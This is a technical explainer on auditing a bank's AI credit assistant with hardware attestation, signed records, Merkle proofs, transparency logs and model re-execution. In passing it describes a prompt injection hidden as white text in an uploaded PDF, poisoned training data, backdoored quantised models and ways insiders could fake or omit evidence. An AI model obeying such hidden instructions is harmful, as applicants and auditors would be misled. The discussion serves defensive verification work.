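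Sokolov later repeated the machine checks with Veraison, an open-source verifier, again using an emulated TPM. This time, the hash of the outcome went into register 4. Veraison returned "affirming" for the good state. It returned "contraindicated" when the register held the hash of a different outcome and when one byte of the quote was altered.

In the case with the different outcome, Sokolov reports that Veraison gave the machine's executable files a rating of 33, which is only a warning, although the overall status was contraindicated. An auditor should therefore ask for the individual ratings as well as the status. Even a status of "none" can mean three things in the draft by Voit and colleagues: 0 means too little evidence, 1 means evidence that the verifier couldn't evaluate, and −1 means that the verifier malfunctioned.

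The run also showed that Veraison's unmodified reference scheme for TPMs checked the signature and the registers but never compared the nonce in the quote with the one it had sent. Sokolov didn't submit an old quote, but concludes that one could have received an affirming result. The fault is in a community-maintained reference scheme, and an operator can fix it by adding the comparison. The June auditor should still compare the nonces directly, whatever the March result was.

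Another difficulty is that each record added to a register changes its value, so no fixed reference value can match. Sokolov's remedy is to approve the value the register holds before the first record. The verifier starts from that value, replays the recorded extensions as it would replay a boot log, and compares the result with the signed digest.

### Who chose the hash?

All this binding depends on a value the caller chooses. Suppose that at 11:21 on 4 March a bank engineer dislikes the assistant's answer, types a more careful one, hashes it and requests a quote with that hash as the caller-supplied data. The GPU server is in its approved state and the nonce is fresh, so the quote passes every check. As Sokolov acknowledges, even a hardware TPM would prove only that somebody supplied this hash while the machine was in this state. It would not prove that the model produced the text.

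The bank can narrow the gap by controlling which software can sign records. A TPM key can have a policy that lists register values, and the TPM will use the key only while its registers hold those values. The AK can also sign a statement containing that key's name, which is a hash that covers the policy. An auditor can then confirm that the key used to sign the March record worked only on a server that had booted approved software.

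However, the policy can't practically include PCR 10 because its value varies with the order in which files load. Any program with access to the TPM, including a script the engineer wrote that morning, could therefore use the key after an approved boot.

A better design starts the recording program early, from the startup files that measured boot covers:

1. The recorder starts before any other service and generates a new signing key in its own memory.
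2. It requests a quote that contains the hash of the new public key, while an agreed register still holds zero.
3. It extends that register with a fixed value.
4. From then on, it signs each record with the new key.

A program that starts later can't get an equivalent quote for its own key, because the register no longer holds zero and software can't reset it without restarting the server. The bank has to pick the register carefully, since software can reset a few of them without a restart. The recorder can also sign thousands of records a second, because the TPM signs only once per boot.

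The key now sits in ordinary memory, so it is as exposed to administrators as the assistant's SVID key. To keep the key from the host's administrators, a recorder on a server with a TEE could generate it inside the protected area and put the key's hash in the processor's report.

The auditor then knows that the approved recorder signed the answer, but must still check where the recorder's code gets its text. If the recorder accepts text from any local program, the engineer can submit the typed answer to it. If the recorder is part of the assistant and hashes the model's output in the same function that sends it to the officer, the engineer would have to exploit a fault in the running program or read the key from memory to get the typed answer signed. Someone outside the bank should have reviewed that function before March. Even then, the evidence identifies only the program that handled the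 output. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish this from evidence that a specific model produced a specific output, which requires other methods.

### One signature for 10,000 records

If the assistant answers 10,000 questions on a busy day and each quote takes half a second, a separate quote for every answer would occupy the TPM for 83 minutes. A Merkle tree lets one quote cover all the records, and the auditor can still check any record separately.

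With four records, the recorder hashes each record to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then combines them in pairs:

**a = H(h1 || h2)**

**b = H(h3 || h4)**

**root = H(a || b)**

The quote includes only the root. To prove that record 3 was in the tree, the bank supplies the record, h4 and a. The auditor hashes the record to get h3, computes b from h3 and h4, computes the root from a and b, and compares it with the signed root. An altered record would produce a different root.

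Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold and adds one hash to the proof. Thirteen levels hold 2^13 = 8,192 records, which is too few for 10,000, and fourteen hold 2^14 = 16,384. A proof for any of the 10,000 records therefore needs at most 14 hashes, which take up 448 bytes at 32 bytes each.

With one tree a day, the morning's records would have no quote until evening. The bank could build a tree every minute instead. Over an eight-hour day, 10,000 records come to about 21 a minute, so each proof would need at most five hashes, and the TPM would sign 480 times.

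The proof also protects other applicants, because the auditor sees hashes instead of their files. That protection fails if a record is easy to guess. If a neighbouring record contained only an application number and "approve" or "decline", anyone could hash both versions and see which one matched. To prevent this, the recorder should add a long random number to each record before hashing it.

#### Keeping the root outside the bank

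The root needs to be stored where the bank can't change it, such as in a transparency log like the one Apple uses for its software measurements. Such a log is append-only and is usually a single growing Merkle tree. Its operator can give an inclusion proof, which uses the method above to show that an entry is in the tree. The operator can also give a consistency proof, which shows that the June tree contains the whole March tree unchanged, with new entries only at the end.

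The operator could still keep two trees and show one to the auditor and the other to the applicant's lawyer. To prevent this, independent witnesses save the log's root at regular intervals and compare their copies. The IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a draft for logging the operations of AI agents, combines the two proofs with signed receipts and witnesses. By default, each platform has its own log, so if the bank ran both the platform and its log, the auditor would depend on the witnesses.

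A log entry proves only what was recorded in it. *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, by Brian Trzupek of the certificate company DigiCert, shows a working example in which a new protected virtual machine submits its first quote to Rekor, a public log, and a key service then releases the model's decryption key to the machine. An auditor could use that entry to date the deployment, but it wouldn't help with the disputed answer because it contains no hash of any later answer.

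### Checking the bundle in June

The auditor should collect the nonces, the log roots and the approved reference values from the outside parties that kept them, and take only the rest from the bank. The check can then go as follows:

1. Hash the archived bytes of the 4 March answer and compare the result with the hash in the record.
2. Verify the record's signature. Confirm from the startup quote that the recorder's key belongs to approved software.
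3. Follow the Merkle proof from the record to the root. Find that root in the log, note when it arrived, and ask for a consistency proof from the March log to the June one.
4. Run the eight quote checks on the first quote taken after the session. Recompute its caller-supplied data from the root and the archived nonce.
5. Check that every certificate was valid at 11:20 on 4 March, using the trust bundle from that day.
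6. Look for revocations since March, and find out when each problem began.
7. Compare the measurements with the reference values archived in March, and then with the current ones.
8. Verify the signature on the March attestation result, and read its individual ratings and the policy behind them.
9. Check the SVID against the registration entry, and the saved handshake against the hash in the record.
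10. Confirm that all these items concern the same server, boot and session.
11. Give each claim one of Zhao's three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable.

Step 10 is needed because a bundle can consist entirely of valid items that don't belong together. The IETF's *Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026) gives the example of a valid permit for one action and a valid approval for another, which together authorise neither. The bank's equivalent would be a genuine quote from the first GPU server filed with a genuine record from the second.

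Steps 5 and 6 depend on a trustworthy date. A signature made while its certificate was valid remains good evidence after the certificate expires. But somebody who obtained the key in May could sign a new record and date it 4 March. The log rules this out if it received the root on 4 March, because the record must have existed by then.

| What the auditor learns in June | Effect on a record whose root reached the log on 4 March |
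|---|---|
| The SPIRE root certificate expired on 1 April | None, because it was valid during the session |
| The bank revoked the AK's certificate in May when it replaced the server | None |
| A thief copied the recorder's key in May | None, because the record is older than the theft |
| A thief may have copied the recorder's key in February | The thief could have signed the record, so claim 5 is undecidable without other evidence |
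| The TPM's manufacturer disclosed in May that the chip had always leaked its keys | The same, and the quotes are doubtful too |

Without the log entry, the May theft would be as damaging as the February one. A revocation notice often gives only the date someone reported the problem, so the auditor should ask the issuer when the problem could have started.

Step 7 needs two comparisons. The March values show whether the server was running what the bank had approved at the time. The current values, from June, reflect what people have learned since, such as a flaw in the March kernel. If the auditor used only the June values and the supplier had deleted old versions from that list, a server that was running approved software in March could look compromised.

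If all the steps succeed, claim 5 has good support: approved software on the bank's server recorded this answer in this session, and nobody has changed the record since it reached the log.

### Missing records

Every step so far starts from an existing record, but for claim 6 the auditor has to look for missing ones. The available methods detect different kinds of loss.

A hash chain reveals whether a record has been removed from the middle. It doesn't reveal whether the newest records have been removed, because no later record contains their hashes. It also doesn't prevent the bank from keeping two versions of the chain and showing them to different people. Sokolov's draft notes both weaknesses. An outside party that holds the latest hash can detect either problem.

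A counter reveals how many records there should be. TPMs can keep counters that software can raise but never lower, and the AK can sign their values. Suppose the recorder raises the counter for each record, and an outside service collects signed readings of 38,400 at 9:00 and 48,400 at 17:00. The bank owes the auditor 10,000 records for that period. If it produces 9,999, one is missing, and if each record includes its number, the auditor can tell which. The recorder might also have crashed after raising the counter and before saving the record, so a gap needs an explanation before anyone treats it as concealment. (A TPM's permanent memory wears out with repeated writing, so a busy service would raise the counter once per batch and put the batch's size in the signed root.)

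Extending a register with each record has a similar effect. The bank would have to supply every record since the last restart, or at least each record's hash, for the replay to match the quote.

To help auditors interpret gaps in the records, the recorder sends a signed message, called a heartbeat, to an outside service every minute, even when there is nothing to record. If the bank has no records between 11:10 and 11:20 but all ten heartbeats arrived, the recorder was running and received nothing. If the heartbeats stopped too, the auditor knows which period to investigate, though a network failure would look the same as a deliberate stop.

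| What happened | Hash chain | Counter | Heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted a record from the middle of the file | Detects it | Detects it | Doesn't |
| Someone deleted the newest records | Only if an outsider holds the latest hash | Detects it | Doesn't |
| Someone stopped the recorder for ten minutes | Doesn't | Doesn't | Detects it |
| A session ran on a server with no recorder | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't |

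In the last row, an officer's question goes to the test server. The recorder on the GPU server receives nothing, so the counter does not change, the heartbeats continue, and the log contains every submitted record. Zhao's argument about the hundredth answer applies here too, and better hardware does not affect it, because the GPU server's TPM has no connection to sessions that other machines handle.

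Only a separate source can expose such a session. The officers' application could count the questions it sends, or the gateway could count connections. If the count was 10,003 and the bank produced 10,000 records, the auditor could ask about the three missing records. The bank controls the gateway too, so the count is stronger evidence if an outside service collects it daily, before anyone knows which answers will be disputed. The applicant would also have evidence if the decision letter included the hash of the assistant's record. The bank would then have to produce a matching record or admit that it had none.

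The bank can also make an unrecorded answer less useful. The officers' application could display an answer only after receiving a signed receipt for its record, and the loan system could reject any decision that doesn't cite a record in the log. The auditor could then test whether every credit decision entered between 1 and 31 March cites a logged record, which is a narrower claim than claim 6. Checking the loan system's list of decisions against the log would be enough to test this, provided the list is complete. An officer could still read an answer from the test server on another screen, repeat the question until the approved assistant gave the same answer, and cite only the last record.

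## Can attestation show which model ran?

A bank that handed over every record could still have served the wrong model. Claim 7 on its list is that the server loaded version 3 with the approved settings. Measured boot can't support this claim, because it ends before the assistant reads the model's weights. The boot registers hold the same values whether the assistant then loads version 2, version 3 or an altered copy. The auditor can check the claim only if measured software identified the weights and settings before using them and recorded the result in signed evidence.

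### Four ways to identify the weights

Suppose version 3 has 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, so its files take up 140 GB. The simplest method is to hash the files as the assistant loads them. IMA can do this if its policy covers them, or the assistant can compute the hash and extend a register itself. At 2 GB a second, hashing version 3 takes 70 seconds. Spina and colleagues consider the delay unacceptable for model files, which can exceed 100 GB. The delay may be unacceptable for a cloud service that starts new copies whenever traffic rises, but the bank's server might load its model only once a week. If the assistant does the hashing, it should hash the same bytes it copies into memory, because an administrator could replace the file between two separate reads.

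A read-only disk verified with Linux's dm-verity feature avoids most of the wait. The bank divides the disk into small blocks, builds a Merkle tree over them in advance and puts the root hash in the kernel's startup settings, which measured boot can cover. Whenever a program reads a block, the kernel checks it against the tree and returns an error if it doesn't match, so the assistant can start without hashing all 140 GB. But the root hash identifies the whole disk. If the disk holds both version 2 and version 3, the auditor can't tell from the hash which one the assistant loaded, so the bank should keep only one model on it.

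A signed manifest is a list of a model's files and their hashes, signed by the publisher. It gives the auditor a reference value for version 3 that doesn't come from the bank. An individual Internet-Draft by Sharif proposes such signatures for the original weights and compressed versions. The manifest describes only files, so the bank still has to show what its server loaded. The publisher will also have signed version 2's manifest, so a program that accepted any valid signature would have raised no alarm during the week when the engineer went back to version 2.

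The bank could also keep the weights encrypted and let only an attested machine have the key. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes this method for companies that want to run a secret model on a customer's hardware:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key broker, a service that stores keys and releases them under set conditions.
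2. A protected virtual machine starts on the customer's server and asks the broker for the key.
3. The virtual machine sends its attestation evidence, and a verifier appraises it.
4. If the evidence passes, the broker releases the key into protected memory, where the virtual machine decrypts the model.

The customer's administrators never see the weights. Version 3 is public, so the bank doesn't need to keep its weights secret, but the broker's records would still help an auditor by giving the date and time when an approved virtual machine became able to read a particular encrypted file.

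### Is encryption as good as a hash?

Spina and colleagues recommend authenticated encryption for large models, which they say provides "equivalent integrity assurance" without the delay of hashing at boot. It adds a short tag to the encrypted file, computed from the key and the contents. The software that decrypts the file recomputes the tag and rejects the file if the tags differ. Without the key, nobody can alter the file and produce a matching tag.

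The claim of equivalence is right about an intruder who can write to the bank's storage but doesn't have the key, but it is wrong about the bank itself. If the engineer has the key, the engineer can use it to encrypt version 2. The tag will be valid, so the server will decrypt and run version 2 without an error. A valid tag therefore shows that someone with the key made the file and that nobody without the key has changed it, but it doesn't show which model the file contains.

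The framework also recommends recording "the resulting digest" as evidence, but it matters a great deal which digest the bank records:

- **The tag.** Under AES-GCM, a very common method, someone with the key can make two different files with the same tag by adjusting as little as 16 bytes in one of them. In version 3, that is the space of eight parameters.
- **A hash of the encrypted file.** This doesn't have the tag's weakness, but the auditor needs the key to connect it with version 3. It also changes whenever the bank encrypts the model again.
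- **A hash of the decrypted weights.** The auditor can compare it directly with the publisher's manifest.

The auditor needs the last of these. The software already processes every byte during decryption, so it can compute the hash in the same pass, and skipping the hash saves less time than the framework implies.

Encryption would be better evidence if someone outside the bank controlled the key. Suppose the auditor's firm encrypted version 3 with a key that it used for nothing else, and released the key only to attested virtual machines whose memory the bank's staff couldn't read. A successful decryption would then show that the decrypted model was version 3. The auditor would still have to check that the measured assistant couldn't load a model from anywhere else.

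### Settings outside the weights

The same weights can give different answers. For example, the decoding settings control how the assistant chooses each word from the model's scores. Suppose the model scores "unstable" one point higher than "stable" and no other word is plausible. The probability that the assistant writes "unstable" is then

**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/T))**

where T is a setting called the temperature. The probability is 88% at T = 0.5, 73% at T = 1 and 62% at T = 2. The hash of the weights is the same in all three cases.

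Spina and colleagues' framework has seven controls for AI systems. They cover some of these settings and not others:

| What can change | How it might change at the bank | Does a MITRE control cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, a small file of adjustments to the weights | Someone adds an adapter trained on last year's refusals | Not by name, though a signed manifest could list it |
| Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits | The server rounds the weights to 4 bits as it loads them | Not by name; a manifest can identify a quantised file, but not rounding during loading |
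| Tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes | A new version splits income figures differently | Yes, in the signed manifest |
| System prompt, the standing instructions to the model | Someone adds a line about freelance income | Yes, by hashing the file |
| Filter rules | Someone raises a threshold so that the filter blocks less | Yes, by hashing the file |
| Decoding settings | An engineer raises the temperature | Not by name |
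| Retrieved documents | The assistant reads an outdated lending policy | Partly, through a signed list of approved sources |
| Python code loaded while the assistant runs | A plugin replaces the function that calls the filter | Only indirectly, through monitoring of behaviour |

The framework relies on IMA to hash the configuration files that hold the system prompt and filter rules when the assistant loads them. If the bank wrote its rules into the program's source code instead, the hash of the container image would cover them, but the auditor couldn't tell a rule change from any other change to the program. Spina and colleagues therefore advise keeping the rules in separate files.

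The list of approved sources may contain hashes of document collections or only the addresses of databases. With only an address, the auditor can see where the assistant looked on 4 March but not what was there, because the bank may have changed the contents since. The framework also checks that the running assistant connects only to listed sources. This check would catch a query to an unlisted database but not an outdated policy in an approved one. To cover that case, the recorder should hash the passages the assistant gave to the model.

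Dynamically loaded Python is the hardest item in the table. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that IMA works best for compiled programs and fixed files, and may miss code that a program fetches or generates while running. They recommend also monitoring the assistant's system calls and network connections. That monitoring would probably miss a plugin that skipped the filter without opening a new connection. The bank would do better to ship all the code in a read-only image and stop the assistant from loading anything else. *Who Governs the Machine?* similarly suggests fixing an agent's tools before it starts so that the initial measurement can include them. The paper presents this as a speculative idea, not something operators can already buy.

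Since some settings can change between one question and the next, the bank should record them with every answer. The recorder could combine them into one value:

**config = H(weights || adapter || tokenizer || system prompt || filter rules || decoding settings)**

Each item in the brackets is itself a hash, and the rules would include the filter's on/off setting. The recorder should also keep the separate hashes so that the auditor can see which item differs from the approved one. In the week when the server ran version 2, every record would have contained a weights hash that didn't match the approved one, even though the label still read "version 3". Sokolov adds that to reproduce an answer by rerunning the model, an auditor would also need the state of its random number generator.

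Claim 7 has good support if the recorder is measured and reviewed and hashes what the assistant really uses. If the bank hashed the weights but not the system prompt, the auditor should split the claim and call the part about the prompt undecidable.

### What a confidential GPU reports

The bank's model runs on GPUs, which have their own memory and firmware, so the auditor may also want evidence from them. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes this as extending the trust boundary beyond the CPU. The GPU can sign a report about itself, and it opens an encrypted link to its driver, which runs in a virtual machine protected by the CPU's TEE. A server with only a TPM has no TEE to protect that virtual machine.

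NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier can state after checking the report. Version 3.0 has 31 detailed claims, which cover:

- the GPU's model and identifier
- the versions of its driver and of its VBIOS, the firmware that starts it
- whether its measurements match NVIDIA's reference values for the driver and VBIOS
- whether the signatures and certificates are valid
- whether the nonce is the one that the verifier sent
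- whether secure boot and debugging are on

None of the claims covers the weights or anything else that a customer puts into GPU memory. One claim compares "runtime measurements" with reference values for NVIDIA's own driver and firmware, so it does not check the running model. Spina and colleagues expect a GPU report to show that confidential mode is on. NVIDIA's list has no separate claim for this, so an auditor should ask how the verifier established it.

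Linking attestation to the model's weights depends on the CPU's evidence, which identifies the program that loads them. That program hashes the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. The GPU's report adds that a genuine GPU with approved firmware was available to receive them. If the loading program doesn't compute the hash, every report can be valid without identifying the model.

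#### Joining the two reports

An Intel server with an NVIDIA GPU produces separate evidence for the CPU and the GPU. In the arrangement Intel describes, two independent services verify this evidence. Intel's service appraises the CPU's TEE, and NVIDIA's service compares the GPU's measurements with its reference values. The auditor then has to establish that both results belong to the same session.

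Spina and colleagues do this through the nonces. The GPU's nonce must follow by a fixed rule from the same inputs as the CPU's, such as the verifier's nonce and the hash of the server's TLS key. One possible rule is:

**GPU nonce = H("GPU" || nonce || H(TLS public key))**

The verifier can recompute this value, so a GPU report from an earlier session would fail the comparison. A cuckoo attack would still be possible, because a malicious program could forward the nonce to a GPU in another server. To prevent this, the approved software in the virtual machine has to check the GPU at the other end of its own encrypted link.

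Version 3 wouldn't fit in a single H100, which has 80 GB of memory, so the bank might use a server with eight. Spina and colleagues require a separate report from each GPU, and one failure counts as a failure of the whole server. The bank must also disclose how many GPUs the server has. Otherwise it could submit seven good reports and leave out the eighth GPU. With a check every minute, eight GPUs produce 11,520 reports a day, and Spina and colleagues leave operators to work out whether they can handle that many.

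An auditor should also find out how the bank divided up the GPUs. In a mode described in NVIDIA's release notes, each protected virtual machine gets one GPU, and a server can host several of them. Eight reports from such a server could concern eight separate workloads, only one of which was the credit assistant. An optional NVIDIA claim identifies the links between a GPU and the switches that connect it to other GPUs, which could help a verifier confirm that a group of GPUs belongs together.

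A GPU can fail attestation even if no one has tampered with it. NVIDIA can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel in a Hopper GPU, and this repair changes the GPU's measurements. According to an NVIDIA advisory, drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate, so the repaired GPU fails attestation. If the bank's March evidence contained a failed GPU attestation, the auditor should check the driver version and repair history before concluding anything about the model.

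### A model behind another company's API

All of these methods require access to the weights. If the bank had instead built its assistant on a model that another company hosts and offers through an API, it would send the question and receive an answer, but it would have no weights file to hash.

The sample record on the *TRACE* project page names Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer, Anthropic, does not release its weights, yet the record contains a SHA-256 digest of them. The agent's operator couldn't have computed the digest, and the page doesn't identify who did. The page links the model field to the AI bill of materials, an inventory of a model's components, which suggests that software would copy the digest from a document rather than measure anything.

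The same record contains a measurement from an AMD processor. In a hosted deployment, that processor would be in the machine that runs the agent, while Claude would run on different machines. Someone reading the record quickly could wrongly conclude that the hardware had measured the model. Unless the provider has signed the digest, an auditor should treat it as the operator's assertion. Software that can't obtain a digest should leave the field empty.

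A digest signed by the provider would be somewhat better. The auditor could check whether it changed between March and June, and whether it matches the digest in a published evaluation. But the auditor would still have to trust the provider, and providers can have a reason to substitute a cheaper model. Sharif lists silent substitution by API providers among the threats the draft addresses. FrasiertheLion, in *Verifying AI Model Integrity*, raises the same concern about hosted open-weight models, which a provider might quietly serve in a quantised version.

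With its own attested recorder, the bank could support the narrower claim that its assistant sent this question to the provider's address and received this answer, along with the model name that the API returned. For claim 7, the auditor should return "undecidable" and name the provider's attestation evidence as the missing record. To produce that evidence, the provider would have to run the model in a TEE, hash the weights there, and bind the evidence to the connection from the bank's assistant. Some researchers instead try to identify a model from its answers, which is a different kind of evidence.

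### Benchmarks inside a TEE

A provider can do this without showing its weights to anyone. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that also connects the served model to the result of a safety test. Their protocol has three steps, of which the first is optional:

1. **Preparation.** The provider sends its encrypted model to a TEE, which quantises it. The TEE signs a statement that links the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version.
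2. **Audit.** The provider sends the encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement in a transparency log, with the result and the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
3. **Use.** Another TEE loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. With each answer, it returns a signed statement that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

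The auditor never sees the weights, and the provider can't train the model on the test questions because it never sees them. The statement in step 3 is close to what the June auditor needs, because one signature covers both the model's hash and the disputed answer.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE without GPU support, and a quantised version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarisation and toxic output. They compared it with the same model on ordinary processors and with an unquantised version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU:

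| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as GPU inference at $0.12. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor, which cost $2.61. Most of the difference between the enclave and the GPU comes from running a language model without a GPU. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary four-core machine, mainly because it needed a larger instance.

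At 1.84 tokens a second, a 300-token answer would take 163 seconds, so the bank couldn't use the prototype for its officers. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version with confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they didn't build one. They also wrote in 2025 that confidential computing didn't work across several GPUs, but Spina and colleagues' framework already includes rules for servers with eight GPUs.

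The preparation step has a weakness that faster hardware won't remove. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could test the quantised model, deploy the original and present the test as a valid approximation. The signed statement proves that the quantised model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues' quantised model scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the original on general knowledge, although a shorter context may explain part of the gap. Sharif's draft cites 2025 research in which attackers planted harmful behaviour in quantised models that passed standard security checks, with a success rate of 88.7%. If the bank serves the original, the auditor should ask for a test of that model.

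The published protocol also omits some details a real service would need, including protection against replayed messages. The statement that accompanies each answer has no separate place for a system prompt, an adapter or decoding settings. If, after the audit, the bank added its own instructions about unstable income, the model's hash would still match, and each answer would come with a score the model had received without those instructions.

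## What does attestation say about the outputs?

Suppose the auditor has settled claim 7, and version 3 with the approved settings wrote the answer of 4 March. Claim 8, that the output was correct, safe or lawful, is still open. An answer can be correct in the sense that the software did its sums properly, or in the sense that what it says is true. It therefore helps to separate three properties:

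| Property | Question about the 4 March answer | Where the auditor finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Which program on which machine produced it? | The quotes, certificates and signed records |
| Correct computation | Is it what version 3 computes from this input with these settings? | A second run of the model, or a mathematical proof |
| Acceptability | Was it true, fair and lawful to use? | The applicant's accounts, comparable cases and the law |

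Attestation is evidence of provenance, but it supports correct computation only indirectly, because approved software can have bugs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's model service that for weeks kept the software from choosing the most likely next words. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back. If Anthropic had attested those servers, the measurements would presumably have matched, because the faulty program was the one Anthropic meant to run.

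### Bad answers with valid evidence

The applicant might be a freelance translator whose clients pay once a quarter. The assistant classifies the income as unstable because eight months of the year have no deposit, although the yearly total has barely changed in five years. The answer is false even though every signature in the bundle is valid, and the auditor can discover the error only by reading the bank statements.

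Discrimination is harder to detect because it may not show in any single answer. Suppose the assistant calls income unstable for 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and for 12% of other applicants with similar accounts. The auditor would find this only by comparing many records, and the comparison means little if the bank could leave out the embarrassing ones. Evidence for claim 6 therefore helps the auditor investigate claim 8 but can't settle it.

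An outsider can also steer the assistant. Another applicant uploads a PDF that contains, in white text on a white page, an instruction to describe the income as stable. The officer doesn't see the instruction, but the assistant reads it. This attack, called prompt injection, changes no program, weights or settings file, so all the measurements stay the same. Spina and colleagues place it outside the scope of infrastructure attestation. The signed record can still help afterwards if the recorder hashed the full text that the model received, because the bank then can't remove the hidden instruction from its archive undetected, and the auditor can find it there. If the recorder hashed only the officer's question, the bundle contains no protected trace of the attack.

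Attestation also cannot detect poisoned training data, because a hash comparison detects only changes made after the reference value was computed. Suppose someone released thousands of invented loan files in which freelancers default, and the publisher unknowingly trained version 3 on them, then hashed the finished weights and signed the manifest. The bank's server loads those same weights, so the hashes match.

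A data-only attack changes the values a running program uses, but not its code or the order in which the code runs. Spina and colleagues give two examples: flipping the flag that marks a user as an administrator, and SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles a database command through an input field. At the bank, such a command could change an applicant's yearly income from 48,000 to 4,800 before the assistant reads it. According to the framework, these attacks don't trigger its monitoring of the kernel or of program behaviour. The framework relies on outside tools to detect gradual shifts in a model's outputs and doesn't yet define a format for their results.

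### Running the model again

To check the computation, the auditor could run version 3 on the archived input and see whether the same answer comes out. The weights are public, so this is possible in principle. The auditor would have to reproduce all of the following:

- the weights and all the settings that the recorder hashed
- the complete input, including any retrieved passages
- the state of the random number generator when the answer began
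- the numerical pipeline, which means the type and number of GPUs, the software versions and the order of the arithmetic

The random state is easy to record incorrectly. Sokolov notes that the seed, the number a random number generator starts from, is enough to identify that state only if the software reset the generator with that seed and used a fixed algorithm. If the bank's server had used one generator for all its officers since the morning, the generator's state at 11:20 would depend on every earlier answer.

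Who chooses the seed also matters. In the earlier example, the assistant writes "unstable" with 73% probability at temperature 1, and "stable" otherwise. An officer who wants "stable" and can pick the seed has a 79% chance of finding one that produces it within five tries, and the answer would still be reproducible. To prevent this, someone other than the bank should supply the seed, or the software should derive it from a nonce that the bank can't choose.

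#### Why the same sum can give two results

Even with the right random state, the second run can differ. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

**(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100**

**100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101**

A GPU splits long sums among many processing units, and the order in which it combines the parts can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A different order can change the total slightly, and if two words are almost tied, that can change which one the model writes. Every later word depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even with greedy decoding, which always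 takes the highest-scoring word rather than choosing randomly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that such hardware-related factors are often beyond a user's control.

Operators can remove most of this variation on fixed hardware by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have recently adopted this approach. *LLM-42* proposes a different method, in which the server generates text at normal speed, a verifier checks it, and the server rolls back any text that fails the check. The paper lists auditing among the tasks that need this consistency.

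If the bank had used such a mode in March, an exact match in June would be strong evidence that version 3 computes this answer from this input. The match alone wouldn't show that the bank's server did so on 4 March, because the bank could have run version 3 in May and filed the result, but the quote and the log entry rule that out. Without such a mode, a mismatch proves very little.

### Comparing a sample statistically

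Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, tolerates small rounding differences. It relies on the way many servers pick words. The software adds random noise to the model's score for each word, and the highest total wins:

**total = score + T × noise**

Both sides use the same seed, so they get the same noise. Suppose version 3 scores "unstable" at 3 and "stable" at 2, the noise is 0.2 and 0.9, and T is 1. The totals are 3.2 and 2.9, so the assistant should have written "unstable". If the record has "stable", the gap is 0.3. Rounding could explain a gap of 0.001, but probably not repeated gaps of 0.3. The auditor averages the gaps over many words and compares the result with runs on trusted hardware.

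The auditor can check a finished text by running it through the model in one pass, which Karvonen and colleagues say is three to five times as fast as generating it. In their tests, over 98% of tokens (words or parts of words) matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model quantised to 4 bits from honest runs almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation. It was weaker when the honest runs came from two types of GPU. For one Qwen model, the auditor could then hardly distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the approved 1.0.

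A small sample would be enough to catch the week when the bank's server ran version 2. If the auditor picks 20 answers from March at random, and the bank gave about the same number each day, the chance that none comes from that week is (24/31)^20, or 0.6%. If only one answer in 10,000 was altered, a sample of 20 would miss it 99.8% of the time, so the auditor should always include the disputed answer.

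Some methods compare the model's internal values, called activations, instead of its word choices. The server stores a short fingerprint of them with each answer, and the auditor recomputes it. *TOPLOC*, one such method, reports no false positives or negatives in its own tests, including those that changed the model's precision. Karvonen and colleagues dispute this for quantisation, and present a fingerprint of their own that detects 4-bit models from two tokens. They also point out that any activation fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text. If the bank's engineer typed a more careful answer and ran version 3 over it, the fingerprint would still match. Token-DiFR would probably detect the typed answer, since a person's wording would rarely match the words that the seed selects.

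### Proving the computation

With a cryptographic proof, the auditor needs neither the weights nor a GPU. It is possible to check a calculation with much less work than doing it, as matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's arithmetic, illustrates. Suppose a server claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and columns. The multiplication takes 125 billion steps by the usual method. A checker can instead pick a random column of 5,000 numbers, r, and test whether

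**A × (B × r) = C × r**

This takes 75 million steps, and a wrong C almost never passes if the numbers are drawn from a large enough range. Proof systems extend such ideas to the whole model and let the checker work from a commitment to the weights. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret.

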